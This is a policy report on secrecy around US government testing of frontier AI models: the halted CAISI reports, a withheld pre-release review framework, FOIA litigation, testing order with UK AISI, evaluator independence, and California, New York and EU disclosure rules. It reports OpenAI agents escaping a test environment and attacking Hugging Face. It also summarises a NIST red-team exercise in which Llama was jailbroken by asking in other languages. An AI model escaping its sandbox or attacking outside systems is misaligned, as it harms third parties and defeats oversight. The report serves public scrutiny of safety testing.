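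In the order he signed on 2 June, President Trump told agencies to create a classified process for deciding which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". He also asked for a voluntary framework for reviewing those models, under which the government gets up to 30 days of exclusive access and "trusted partners" can use a model before the public does.

The Hindustan Times article says that about a week later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued testing in private. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross wanted more control over testing. Meanwhile, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was calling for the centre to have more money and responsibility.

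On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before the suspension, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The findings were unpublished, so customers who lost access couldn't judge whether the suspension was justified.

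The White House finished the framework by the start of August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish the text. An official told the news site Axios that the contents were unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the framework from press reports, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects. According to these reports, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes models that anyone can download. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs every use and restricts its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

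In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It sued them on 1 September. The government soon sent it 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials.

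The two sides then reached an agreement about the records, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

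| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of official deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | The privacy of official deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality |

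According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national-security exemption applies only to records that the government has properly classified, so the letter seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

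By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director and no new public reports. Two former officials told The Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

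### The case for secrecy, and the case against

The White House has argued that parts of the review must stay secret because national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A stronger version of this argument is that a list of the capabilities that most worry the US government might show a foreign intelligence service where the government thinks its own defences are weak.

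The administration has said less about why CAISI's reports stopped. Members of Congress began asking in August, and in November the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have urged the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), but their objections differ. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*) argued that the administration has a record of using its regulatory power to reward some companies and punish others, so nobody should simply trust it to act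 in good faith.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also raises a practical objection. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, and within six weeks OpenAI and two outside groups had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. But people working on remedies can't tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of failure, or whether their remedies conflict with its requirements.

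The government has withheld its methods, its results and its standards together, although the arguments for hiding each are different.

| What the government withholds | Best argument for hiding it | How well the argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and benchmarks | Developers could train models to pass them | Well |
| Results for unreleased models | Rivals might speed up, and attackers might learn what is possible | Partly, since developers publish many such results themselves |
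| The framework's rules | Developers might do only the minimum | Poorly, since the government has shown the rules to selected developers |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would learn who has the model | Partly, since the government could publish how it chooses partners without naming them |
| Drafts and legal advice | Officials speak more freely in private | Well for drafts, poorly for the final framework |

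The third row is the hardest to defend. Hiding a rule can stop people gaming it only if it is hidden from the people who would game it. Here the large developers that met officials in August know the rules, while their smaller competitors, customers and independent researchers do not. (The classified benchmark may still be hidden from the developers too.)

Protect Democracy did not ask for that benchmark. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) also accepts that some technical details should stay classified, and suggests copying the approach used for export controls. For decades, the United States has published the technical limits at which its export rules apply, such as encryption key length, and classified the methods it uses to assess a product. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep its tests secret.

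A simpler trigger for review would be the amount of computing used to train a model, which a developer knows before training starts. De Mooy would use a computing threshold only as a first screen, because a developer can stay just below it, and later training can make a model more dangerous without much extra computing. If the threshold were published, developers would know whether to expect a review, but the result could still depend on a secret test.

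De Mooy also wants a time limit on each review. Once it passed, the developer could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to stop it. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

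Other arguments for opacity don't apply to AI tests at all. A bank supervisor may keep quiet because one depositor's withdrawal hurts the others, but a customer who stops using an unsafe model doesn't make it less safe for anyone else. Morris and Shin's warning applies to announcements much less accurate than what people already know. CAISI can test models that most of its readers have never used, so its reports should usually add to their knowledge, even if its small budget limits how much it can test.

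### Who gains, and who can check

The three questions at the start of this report help show the weaknesses of the US policy. The first is whose welfare the policy improves. The public gains if secrecy keeps useful information from attackers. But secrecy also gives officials more freedom to decide case by case, and it favours companies that know the rules or get early access. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations have early access, and the government has not published how it chose them. Excluded companies can't tell how to qualify.

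Commitment is weaker still. The halt to CAISI's reports was supposed to last while the government implemented the June order. The framework was finished by August, yet the centre was still not publishing in November. Outsiders can't tell whether implementation is still under way or the halt has become permanent. They also haven't seen the framework, so they can't check whether officials follow it. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor a company has to disclose that a review took place, as CBS News notes. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell what the review concluded.

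The public can still read developers' system cards, the work of independent evaluators and reports from UK AISI. The secrecy therefore hides more about what the US government requires and how it decides than about what models can do. But the evaluators and UK AISI need permission to see unreleased models.

Officials can also have motives for secrecy unrelated to security. The unpublished 2024 study of ways to get around AI safeguards is an earlier example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, ran the exercise with the organisation Humane Intelligence. Participants found, for instance, that they could get Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also reportedly found some categories in NIST's own guidance on AI risks too vague to be useful.

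According to The Decoder, people familiar with the study told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity contributed to the decision. The sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. If the accounts are accurate, officials avoided a political conflict by withholding a study that could have shown people who use NIST's guidance where it needed work.

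### Testing across borders

UK AISI has become more important as a public source since CAISI stopped publishing. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Claude Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this doesn't prove that the American tests were worse.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American testers had examined them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request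 to Kelly by publication.

A government may reasonably want to know what a model can do before another government does, even a friendly one, for example so that it can repair its own networks first. The request concerns the order of testing, so it does little harm if the British still get enough time to test before release.

Testers will catch fewer flaws if only an American team, and not a British one as well, tests a model before release. Suppose each team independently finds a given flaw 60 per cent of the time. Together they would miss it 16 per cent of the time, while the American team alone would miss it 40 per cent of the time. The benefit of a second team would be smaller if both used the same methods. UK AISI can test a model once it is on sale, as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

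The order of testing also affects what is published. If the Americans test first and publish nothing, and the British test late or not at all, the public may have only the developer's account when the model goes on sale.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators might fill this gap, especially those embedded in a company. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

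As recently as 5 October, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from also working at another. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had reportedly changed.

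The companies' replies differ from this account and from each other:

| Company | What it told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. |
| OpenAI | It doesn't seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. |

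Anthropic's distinction protects it against an inexperienced evaluator that might reveal something by mistake. But a new evaluator has the most to lose from a dispute, because it has no reputation yet and needs the company's goodwill. Giving the company a right to remove trade secrets, but not to approve the conclusions, would address its stated concern.

Even this narrower right can cause trouble, because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For instance, details of how a company monitors its AI agents would help a competitor, but anyone judging whether the monitoring works needs them. A contract seen by Reuters lets a company block the publication of confidential information, so what can be published depends largely on who decides what is confidential.

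Two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, have worked under such limits. When they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report and suggested changes to its structure, emphasis and tone, and the evaluators made some of those changes. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got.

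They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. A company can therefore affect what an evaluator publishes without using a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what gets reported.

A separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal code and documents. The researchers were escorted and used devices that stayed in the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators expected future evaluations to be more open.

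Some of this secrecy made sense because the researchers had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its main safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked. Still, readers gain a lot from knowing that something is missing, even if they don't know what.

Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 per cent of reviews, and the company removes half of these findings from the public version. The company also removes harmless trade secrets from 30 per cent of the reviews that find no serious problem.

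| Public version that mentions no serious problem | Share of all reviews | Chance that there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions hidden | 90% | 11% |
| Redactions marked, and this version has some | 34% | 29% |
| Redactions marked, and this version has none | 56% | 0% |

If the company hides its redactions, readers must be equally suspicious of every reassuring summary. If it marks them, readers can trust 56 per cent of all reviews completely and question the other 34 per cent. Marking redactions also benefits a company with nothing to hide, because readers can see that it removed nothing. The evaluator could also help by stating whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack.

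In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters notes that the White House accord President Trump and AI executives signed later that month included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work. For now, each evaluator must negotiate with the company it will evaluate.

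### What the law makes developers publish

California has written some of these terms into law in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties fall on companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

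When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. So if a document required by the law contained redactions like those METR and Redwood could not disclose, the public would normally know the redactions had been made.

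Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of reports that the public can't obtain under the state's public records law. They must summarize the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

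Under California's law, the developer whose unreleased model scored 70 per cent on hacking tasks in March would not have to tell the public that month. If the company was already using the model internally, the danger should appear in its next summary to officials. When the model went on sale in June, the developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, but it could leave out how its testers got past the safeguards.

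SB 53 does not specify which tests a company must run. Each company chooses which tests to promise in its framework, but it can't then quietly skip them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the strictest duties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

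The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to run up-to-date tests and give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

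The European arrangement comes closer than California's to requiring both a test and a report, which avoids the danger that a duty to publish will discourage testing. But California gives the public a firmer right to see the results. Under both, outsiders mostly read a summary written by the developer, and only officials can compare it with anything more complete.

These rules cover what developers disclose, not what US government testers do with their own findings. Congress has not written CAISSI's responsibilities into law, and companies have no legal duty to follow its advice. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would give the centre a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million, Transformer reported in July. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. But it would also override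 some state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. Depending on its final wording, such a law could strengthen the government's testers and weaken the state rules that now require developers to publish.
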